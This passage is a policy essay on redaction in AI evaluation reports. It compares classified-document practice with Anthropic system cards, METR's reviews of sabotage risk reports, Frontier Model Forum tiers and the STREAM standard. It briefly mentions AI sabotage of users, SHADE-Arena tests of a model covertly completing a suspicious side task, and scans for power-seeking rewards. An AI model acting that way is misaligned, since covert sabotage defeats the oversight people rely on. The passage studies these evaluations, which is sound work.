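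Claire Whelan and David Naccache demonstrated this in 2004 on a US intelligence briefing of August 6, 2001, which warned that Osama bin Laden wanted to attack the United States. The government had released it with some words blacked out. One sentence said that an operative had told a country's service about bin Laden's plans. The country was blacked out, but the "an" before it was still visible. Whelan and Naccache identified the typeface, measured the gap and used a program to check dictionary words against it.

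| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Words within a few pixels of the right width | 1,530 |
| Words that would make sense in English there | 346 |
| Words that fit the context | 7 |

The seven candidates included "Ugandan", "Ukrainian" and "Egyptian". The reviewer had left the word "an" before the gap, and "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian" take "a", so "Egyptian" was the natural choice. Whelan and Naccache had no official answer to check it against. Their work would have been harder if the reviewer had also bracketed "an". Today a language model could rank the candidates by how well they fit the sentence, which was the slowest step for a person.

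More recent files can leak more than the width of the redacted text. In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Maxwell Bland, Anushya Iyer and Kirill Levchenko tested 11 popular tools for redacting PDFs. Two of them left the covered text in the file. Others removed the text but left shifts smaller than a pixel in the positions of neighboring letters, and these shifts depended on the missing letters. The researchers used them to recover first and last names, and applied the method to hundreds of real redactions, including some in inspector general reports.

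Their method works best when the missing text comes from a short list, such as the surnames in one government office. It would do badly on a missing paragraph, because there are too many possible paragraphs. A reviewer can therefore protect a name or number by removing the whole sentence around it, or by replacing the name or number with a fixed-length label, such as "[name]", and letting the rest of the line move up.

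An evaluator should worry more about the width of a deletion when removing one number from an AI report than when removing a page of laboratory instructions. "The model answered [deleted] of 20 questions" has 21 possible answers, and the width would rule out about half of them by showing whether the number has one digit or two.

#### Two copies

Two differently redacted copies of one document can fill each other's gaps, and so can two separately redacted reports. Thomas Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, told Congress that the same reviewer had processed one White House email from the 1980s twice, days apart. One copy was missing the middle and the other was missing the top and bottom, so his staff could read the whole email.

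Slightly different versions of a document are most easily released when reviewers don't know about each other's work. In the Energy Department, a reviewer can check OpenNet for an earlier release of the same document. Under section 1045.175, agencies also don't have to repeat a review of information they reviewed within the past two years. This rule mainly saves work, but it also reduces the number of differing versions.

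#### Working out the answer

Readers may be able to infer deleted text from what remains. Suppose the reviewer deletes "No camera covers the north corner of the fence" but leaves in the next sentence, "Cameras cover the east, south and west corners well". The second sentence is unclassified by itself, but next to a gap it reveals the secret. A missing test score can do the same, because readers will ask which scores the author would have wanted to hide.

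Software can't find this kind of mistake by searching for classified words, because none are left. Comparing the redacted version with the bracketed one, as the Energy Department requires, only confirms that everything in brackets is gone. To find it, someone who hasn't seen the original has to read the public version and try to guess what is missing. The Pentagon's requirement to consider what a reader could combine with public information comes closest to this, but the person who does that check normally knows the secret, which makes it hard to judge how easily someone else could guess it.

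### "No comment"

Sometimes protected information is already public because it leaked or somebody worked it out. Nuclear information, like defense information, stays classified after a leak, but if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the Energy Department will consider whether to declassify it. Until then, people with access to the secret must follow the "no comment" policy in section 1045.65. They may not confirm or add to anything in the open literature that is, or might be, protected nuclear information, and they may not say whether it is classified or accurate.

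The policy has a purpose even though anyone can read the article. An outsider's article is only a claim, and there may be dozens that contradict each other. A weapons designer who confirms one of them tells an adversary which to believe. According to the Department of Energy's booklet for new employees, the fact that classified information is in the public domain is itself classified.

For this to work, employees also have to avoid commenting on false claims. If a spokesperson denied every false article and declined to comment on the true ones, journalists would soon learn that declining to comment meant an article was true. An AI company that denies false rumors about its test results would have the same problem when a true one appeared.

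Agencies can take the same approach to requests for documents. If the mere existence of a document would reveal protected nuclear information, the Energy Department may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists.

The policy also affects sanitization. An engineer who quotes a magazine article on plutonium in an unclassified report must have the report reviewed, even though anyone can buy the magazine, because repeating the claim in an official document would give it the laboratory's authority. The drawback is that experts with clearances can't publicly correct mistakes, even dangerous ones, and sometimes can't discuss facts that outsiders can discuss freely.

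The government broke its own rule in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources and interviews. Most readers could not have told whether he was right, but by asking a judge to block the article as a danger to the country, officials confirmed that he had at least some of it right. They dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the magazine published the article.

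## How AI evaluation reports are edited before publication

AI companies decide most of what to leave out of a report before they write it. The people writing a system card know they can't include a laboratory protocol, so they never put one in. As with Smyth's book on the atomic bomb, the finished text has no gaps to show where something is missing.

Since 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has also published risk reports in which it marks each deletion. It has let an outside group read some of them in full. The group found most of the deletions reasonable and found bigger problems in passages with no deletions.

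### Biology and cyber tests in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic published the setup, the scores and the comparison group, but left out the plans and the grading rubric.

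Anthropic understandably withheld the rubric, because a rubric for a good plan is close to being a plan. But outsiders can't judge how alarming 63% is without knowing which steps earned the points. A plan could reach that score by getting all the easy steps right and failing at the one that stops most people. So could a plan that solved the hard step but was careless about the rest, which would be much more worrying.

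Cyber tests are easier to describe openly. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all of the card's cyber tests. It named four of them: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source code, and Firefox 147 is one release of a web browser. The names help specialists judge how hard the tests were. An attacker also learns which browser release the model was tested on, but this is of little use once most people have updated.

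Publishing the details of a test also lets someone correct them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on May 28 and was corrected on June 3. One section had mentioned a limit of one million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, when the budget had been unlimited. If Anthropic had treated token budgets as sensitive, the mistake could have gone uncorrected.

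Some conclusions in system cards are comparisons with another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. A comparison like this gives an attacker almost no useful information. But, as in derivative classification, any faults in the older card carry over to the new one, including missing details that a skeptic would want.

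### Nuclear tests and government testers

Companies publish least about their models' evaluations of nuclear risk. The Opus 4 system card states that Anthropic doesn't run its own. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and the NNSA gives it only general metrics and guidance. Because Anthropic never receives the details, it can't leak them or be persuaded to publish them.

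In its system cards of early 2025, OpenAI instead wrote its own nuclear questions and published the scores. It warned that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data and so couldn't assess some critical steps in building a weapon. Readers therefore got results from a test that its makers considered incomplete, and none from Anthropic's better-informed test. I can't see how either company could have done much better alone, since the law on Restricted Data limits what a test like OpenAI's may contain and what can be published from one like Anthropic's.

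In 2025, the NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy or medicine. The list was for software the two were working on to flag the worrying conversations, and the agency wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Although it wasn't meant for editing reports, the list shows that nuclear officials can turn what they know into written guidance that a private company can use.

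The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, tends to publish trends and comparisons. According to CSIS, the institute reported in 2025 that the best models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Neither finding reveals any test questions. When the institute published its first results in 2024, it also hid the names of the five models by referring to them by colors, but a company can't hide which model its own system card describes.

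The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and identified them by name. It published scores on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built privately with other agencies and universities. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center didn't need the company's cooperation. A tester who relies on a developer for early access has more reason to withhold details, and readers can't easily tell whether it did so to keep that access or to protect the public.

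Outside testers may also have little to withhold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers can often send a model questions and read its answers, but can't examine its inner workings or learn much about how the company trained it. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a report from such a test doesn't mention the model's training data, the testers may have withheld that information or never received it.

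Charnock and colleagues want developers to share more with testers, using protections already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. They admit that testers with deep access could learn how to get around a model's safeguards. More access would probably improve the tests, but testers would also have more to edit out of their reports.

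### What METR found behind the deletions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has compared the full and public versions of some of Anthropic's reports. These reports mainly cover sabotage, in which a model acts against the people using it, so the comparisons show more about how Anthropic deletes text in general than about how it handles biology.

The first case was a trial run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of this kind. Anthropic published the report on October 28, 2025, together with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had asked METR to judge the deletions on four points:

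- their general nature and scope;
- whether the publicly stated reasons for them were right;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The deletions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the deleted passages fit those reasons. Each deletion was marked where it occurred. METR thought this valuable because an outsider who confirms the marks also assures readers that nobody has quietly changed the rest.

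One group of deletions did matter because it removed evidence for part of the argument, which was that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model and Opus 4.1 wasn't dramatically more capable than Opus 4. The evidence included an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4, which competitors would like to know. METR asked Anthropic to summarize what it had deleted. The final version included a note that METR had received the estimate and some details of the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1.

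The summary served the same purpose as an Unclassified statement in a classification guide, but METR had to ask for it after the report was already in draft. Readers still have to trust METR that the estimate supports the conclusion, and METR wrote that its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied on information the public can't see.

The second case was the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) published on February 10. METR received a version to review on March 3 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on March 12, so this time readers had the report for a month before the outside review appeared.

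The report had five deletions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labeled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security, which here would mean protecting the company's own defenses. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic, and the public would have learned little more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

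METR, an informed outsider, reviewed five deletions and would have given better reasons for two and removed less text in one. That is a respectable result from a small sample, but the reasons METR wanted to change were the vaguest ones. If Anthropic had written down beforehand which details of its defenses were sensitive and why, whoever wrote the footnote could have copied the reason.

### Problems where nothing was deleted

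METR also received information that had never been in the report, some of which changed its assessment. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR at first rated the published information about the scan as a significant problem, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results and described the checks its staff had made. METR's review also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, which Anthropic had told it privately.

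Another example is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no hint of this, because the report had no visible redaction to ask about.

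The clearest case is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The section it reviewed covered the risk that a model could do research on its own and speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any deletions in the section, but the section's argument depended heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and the company had published only a summary of the results.

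Anthropic asked survey participants whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially chose an answer above the lowest one. After contacting them again, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw the list of questions and asked about the follow-up. It learned two things that a reader of the summary couldn't have known:

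- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed that this person had clearly been answering something different.

METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant hadn't answered directly and the other 15 had put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR called the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

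The wording of a staff survey would not help anyone build a weapon. A competitor might learn a little from it, but probably less than from using the model for an afternoon. Anthropic may have had no particular reason for leaving the questions out, since a long report always omits something. If a guide for AI reports had listed survey questions as publishable, Anthropic would have needed a reason to omit them.

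METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to exclude all this evidence. It didn't review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons either, and noted that it lacks expertise in those fields. The public most needs someone to check the deletions in biology, and METR's reviews don't do that.

### Who edits the outside reviewer

METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text on the research section before publication. Anthropic could delete sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic deleted nothing. Anthropic could also veto METR's whole review, because the two were still trying out the process. In future, METR wants the company to be able to make deletions but not veto the review.

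Like the policy half of the Pentagon's prepublication review, the veto went beyond protecting secrets, since the company could have blocked a review simply for being unflattering. METR's freedom to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report made this harder, because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

METR also edits its own test reports for companies. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from one of them, apparently the report on OpenAI's GPT-5. It included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some of the wording of a checklist of assurances, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of the deletions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify that, but with a list like his they at least know what to ask for.

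METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before the summary, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no deleted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. That one sentence has to cover many separate decisions, and a reader can't tell how many there were.

Sharing full reports with outsiders also creates a security risk. On August 31, 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A group that holds unpublished details from several AI companies is an attractive target, and each new reviewer is another place the full text could leak from.

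### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic's rules for deletions are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the most serious risks from its models. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and aims to delete as little as possible from both the public version and the version for all employees with regular clearance. It promises to disclose every deletion in the public version, but only aims to give a brief reason for each, and warns that the reason will often be very general.

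The policy lists four grounds for deleting something:

- legal obligations, such as export controls or contracts;
- intellectual property, including technical details of models and training;
- public safety, which covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

Anthropic adds that this list of reasons isn't exhaustive. The list resembles section 1.4 of the executive order on classification, but the policy has no guide that applies these grounds to particular details. Anthropic could delete both a virus recipe and a trick for getting past a model's refusals under "public safety", and the policy sets no end date for either deletion.

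Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if it meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, the point at which AI progress would double in speed. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. The company's leaders decide whether a report is significantly redacted, although many employees see the full text and can object.

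The first condition is strange for biology. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research, the policy wouldn't require a review, even if Anthropic deleted most of the biology chapter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could still ask for one. It has had that power since Anthropic issued version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026.

When a full review takes place, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and the Trust has to approve them. Anthropic can withhold text from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their views on the same four points about deletions that METR used in 2025.

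Those four points wouldn't reveal whether Anthropic's deletions depended on the results, because a reviewer can find a deletion reasonable without knowing whether Anthropic would have made it if the score had been lower.

The policy also covers cyber tests in less detail than biology. Its triggers for extra reports on individual models mention chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. Anthropic publishes its cyber results in system cards, while its promise to mark each deletion applies to Risk Reports.

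METR reviewed two sections of that August report and published its comments on October 20 and November 5. The first came at least seven weeks after the report. People who decide within days of a model's release whether to trust it won't have an outside opinion on what was deleted from its report. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports because they make the company more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

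### Redaction clauses in law

A company can change its own policy at any time, as Anthropic has done several times in 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is harder to change. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them delete text for reasons the law lists.

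The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it send a full report on a model to the AI Office and publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms.

| | Grounds for removing text | What readers learn about a removal | Who has the full text |
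|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and possibly others | That it exists, usually with a brief reason | Many employees, and outside reviewers if there are any |
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Its character and justification, as far as those concerns allow | The developer, for five years |
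| EU Code of Practice | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information | Nothing in particular, since the public text is a summary | The AI Office |

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version allowed "appropriate redactions" on grounds much like California's, plus employee and customer privacy, and let state officials request a nearly unredacted copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

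None of these texts lists specific protected details. Lawmakers probably couldn't have written such a list, because it would be out of date within a year and might be dangerous to publish. Voluntary documents, such as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for sharing information and the STREAM reporting standard, go into more detail. But a company lawyer working only from California's law has to decide alone whether the "public safety" ground covers a grading rubric, and a lawyer at another company may decide the opposite.

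California's duty to describe the *character* of a deletion is stricter than anything in Anthropic's policy. A footnote reading only "public safety" gives the justification but not the character, which the developer could add by writing "two sentences naming the laboratory steps where the model helped most, removed for public safety." The developer can still be vague if a fuller description would itself cause harm, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would.

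The clause applies only to text that a developer removes from a document, a weakness that also showed up in METR's reviews. The questions in Anthropic's staff survey were never in the report, so there was no removal to describe. A developer could avoid explaining itself by writing a shorter document, though it would still have to include the summaries that the law requires.

The five-year rule may matter more than the footnotes. If a developer has to keep the unredacted text of every report it publishes, an investigator who obtained several could compare them to see whether the company protected the same kind of detail each time, including when the results were embarrassing.

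## Written rules AI evaluators already have for what to disclose

Two voluntary documents published in 2025 offer some help to a company lawyer who has to decide whether "public safety" covers a grading rubric. One is an industry group's list that sorts the contents of a biology report by who may see them. The other is a checklist, written by researchers, of what a report must contain before outsiders can judge it. The list mostly limits disclosure while the checklist requires it, so they will sometimes conflict for a company that follows both.

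### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* is a brief dated March 18, 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It draws on expert discussions and reflects the member companies' preliminary thinking. Besides information hazards, the Forum worries about attention hazards, meaning that a report could alert someone to a way of misusing AI even if it contained no instructions. By default, evaluators should share a detail more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so creates neither hazard.

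The brief covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (testers trying to get harmful help from a model) and uplift studies (comparisons of people working with and without the model). It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for guarding against the model's risks, mainly its developer and sometimes a government agency.

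| Tier | Item | Recommendation | Can the results change the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | State it, without hazardous parts of the threat model | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field, and perhaps a subfield such as virology | For the subfield, in a footnote |
| 1 | High-level methods | Give the type of test and one benchmark question, removing details such as the virus | No |
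| 1 | Methods of public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| 1 | Participants | Describe their biology expertise and experience with the model | In a footnote |
| 1 | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis methodology | Explain how the numbers came about | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Give accuracy, human scores and the general risk level | Yes |
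| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| 1 | Limitations | Describe biases, statistical power and how far the results generalize | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Share with trusted contacts, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Share, including sensitive or proprietary test material | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis | Share what the results imply for risk | Yes |
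| 2 | Model enhancements | Share elicitation methods, such as extra tools and fine-tuning (further training for a task) | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need to act | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Keep private | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Share with developers, evaluators or security agencies that need them | No |

The eleven public items serve the same purpose as the Unclassified entries in a defense guide. An evaluator who wants to leave out the study's limitations can't easily call them hazardous when the industry's own list marks them as public.

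### When the score decides what to publish

Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk because their tier may depend on the results, and the footnotes add two more. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but withhold the name of any model that a test shows has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum makes an exception for models that are already public, since outside security experts may be able to help.

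This recommendation makes withholding depend on the results. That is sensible, because a model's correct answer to a laboratory question might help someone, while a wrong answer would not. But if a company publishes sample tasks for four models in a row and none for the fifth, readers can guess that the fifth model answered correctly.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted argued that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more about every item on the list. Such a report contains less sensitive information, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. The argument is strong, because a careless test can also produce a low score. Conversely, the Forum accepts that researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level.

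An evaluator could keep the safety benefit and avoid most of the suspicion by writing down the condition for publishing before the test. An entry might read "sample answers: public if the model scores below the average expert, otherwise for trusted networks".

### Elicitation, and release after 12 months

Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough consensus to put this in Tier 1. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in a footnote. Evaluators could publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, and share the rest only within trusted networks.

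The compromise is reasonable, but the Forum's table contradicts it by placing "High-Level Model Enhancements" in Tier 2. If a draft report mentioned that testers spent 40 hours on prompts and gave the model web search, a reviewer who looked only at the table would cut the sentence, even though the footnote allows it.

Only one of the 18 items has an end point. Evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it or after a preset time, such as the Forum's example of 12 months. Unlike the fallback date in a defense guide, this time limit could expire while the vulnerability is still dangerous, because it applies even if the developer hasn't patched it. That could be acceptable if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can fix or withdraw it in that time. It makes less sense for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer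 can't patch their copies.

### The tiers compared with a defense guide

| Feature of a defense guide | In the Forum's tiers? | What the tiers contain |
|---|---|---|
| Specific entries | Partly | "High-level" methods are public and "in-depth" methods aren't, with no clear line between them |
| One level per entry | No | Hazardous task examples belong in "Tiers 2 or 3" |
| Stated damage | Partly | Most items have a reason, but it is often just information or attention hazards |
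| Duration | For one item | Until a patch, or a preset time |
| Named authority | No | Evaluators and "teams" decide |
| Challenge route | No | A general invitation to discuss the approach |
| Wording for the public version | Partly | Suggestions, such as hours spent on elicitation |

The lack of an authority to interpret the guidelines probably matters most. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as general rather than absolute, so a company can consult the tiers, make any decision it likes and truthfully say it followed them. If two members disagree about whether a threat model is "fully specified", nobody has the job of settling it, and neither company has to record its answer to guide later decisions.

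These disclosure ranges cause the same trouble as "U-S" (Unclassified to Secret) did at the Pentagon. For example, the Forum advises that the methods of uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private. Those two options differ greatly, since trusted networks include rival AI developers.

The Forum was not trying to write a classification guide, and a brief that covers every biology test at every company can't be as specific as a guide to one radar. The Forum did supply some useful public wording. For example, companies may want to disclose that they excluded virology from a model's training data without listing the excluded files.

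### STREAM, a list of what to include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, lists what a company must disclose to readers about a chemical or biological benchmark. Its eight authors came from METR, GovAI, Stanford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere, and they consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies.

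| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The imagined attacker, and the score that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, whether graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, which safeguards were on, how testers prompted it |
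| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, whether staff disagreed |

The criteria add up to 28, but some are alternatives. Human and automatic graders have separate criteria, for instance, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test.

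Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. A report scores half a point for meeting the whole minimum, a full point if it also includes all or most of the rest, and otherwise nothing. For example, a company earns half a point for a general statement about how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and a full point for giving a rough number of days. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

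The score measures only the reporting. A company could run a terrible test, describe it honestly and get full marks, and readers could then see how bad the test was.

The authors tried to write criteria that different people would apply the same way. They replaced vague questions, such as how the developers built a test, with concrete ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. Five people then graded two published reports with a late draft, and the authors clarified the wording where needed. This is close to testing a guide by giving several reviewers the same passage, and the drafters of the Forum's tiers could have done it just as easily.

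#### How STREAM treats hazardous details

Under STREAM, a company may omit sensitive information without losing points if it confirms in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what a company might omit, including detailed information that isn't widely known about how to acquire a weapon or about specific pathogens. A company can use the same procedure for details they didn't foresee, if it reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

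This works like a classified addendum that a third party can check. For example, a company that withholds its methods for getting past a model's safeguards would show them to an institute, which could confirm that the testers had made a serious attempt. Outsiders still couldn't see the methods, but they wouldn't have to rely only on the company's word.

Companies can also redact part of a test item. STREAM requires one sample question and answer for each test, and it includes an invented example of how to publish one about a dangerous subject. The example hides the pathogen and the property the question asks about, and it replaces the answer with labels giving the number of protocol steps removed and their approximate length. It also gives the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. A reader learns that the test demands a long, detailed laboratory procedure and that the sample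 is of typical difficulty, while an attacker gets almost nothing useful. The labels also describe the character of each deletion, as California's law requires.

The company chooses the witness, and STREAM has no rule for what happens if the witness disagrees. STREAM also defines sensitive details too loosely to ensure that two companies would omit the same ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their examples of risky criteria aren't complete and tell developers to use their best judgment, so the procedure is more or less ad hoc redaction with a witness.

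### What three published reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

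Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by the reporting on at least one test, and eight were fully met. No single test came close to 16. Reporting on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another test in the same report met 8 of 22. The best result in the Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report was 5 of 19.

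Some of the omissions had nothing to do with danger. OpenAI gave its models a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which they had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its recommended version, which requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this wasn't concealment. But a sentence explaining that the easier format might hide progress would have helped.

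Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The human scores for the virology test came from a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have held back elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. As for sample questions, they mention the fear that future models will train on published questions, but a single question adds little to that risk. OpenAI had already shown that publishing a sample is possible by releasing a redacted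 one in 2024.

The Forum's brief recommends that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with hazardous parts removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all founding members of the Forum, but Reed and colleagues found no example question in any of the three reports, which all came out within about 15 weeks of the brief. Perhaps the companies had no time to adjust, but the omission suggests that voluntary guidance has little effect on what they publish, even when they helped to write it.

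The results cover three reports written before STREAM existed, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write the standard they were applying. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so other developers' reports were probably less detailed. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

The checklist *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) asks whether a report fills in every field and, if not, whether it explains the gaps. For an unpublished report, it asks when and where the report will appear. A blank field needs an explanation even if the missing text was never written, so a field for survey questions would have required an explanation for the ones Anthropic left out.

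### Where the two kinds of rule collide

STREAM sets a minimum for disclosure, and the Forum's tiers mostly set a maximum. Where the minimum is below the maximum, as it is for many details, a company can follow both and use its own judgment in between.

| Detail | STREAM | Forum's tiers | Can a company follow both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Required, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Yes |
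| Scores and margin of error on a public benchmark | Required | Public | Yes |
| Disagreements among staff about the risk | Required | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Threat model | Attacker, method of attack and relevant AI abilities required | Full version for trusted networks | Depends on where "full" begins |
| How the evidence led to the risk rating | Required | Detailed version for trusted networks | Partly |
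| Prompts and tools used in elicitation | A high degree of detail for full marks | Trusted networks | No, without a witness |
| Data used to train the model for a biology test | A description for full marks | Private | Only if the description is general |

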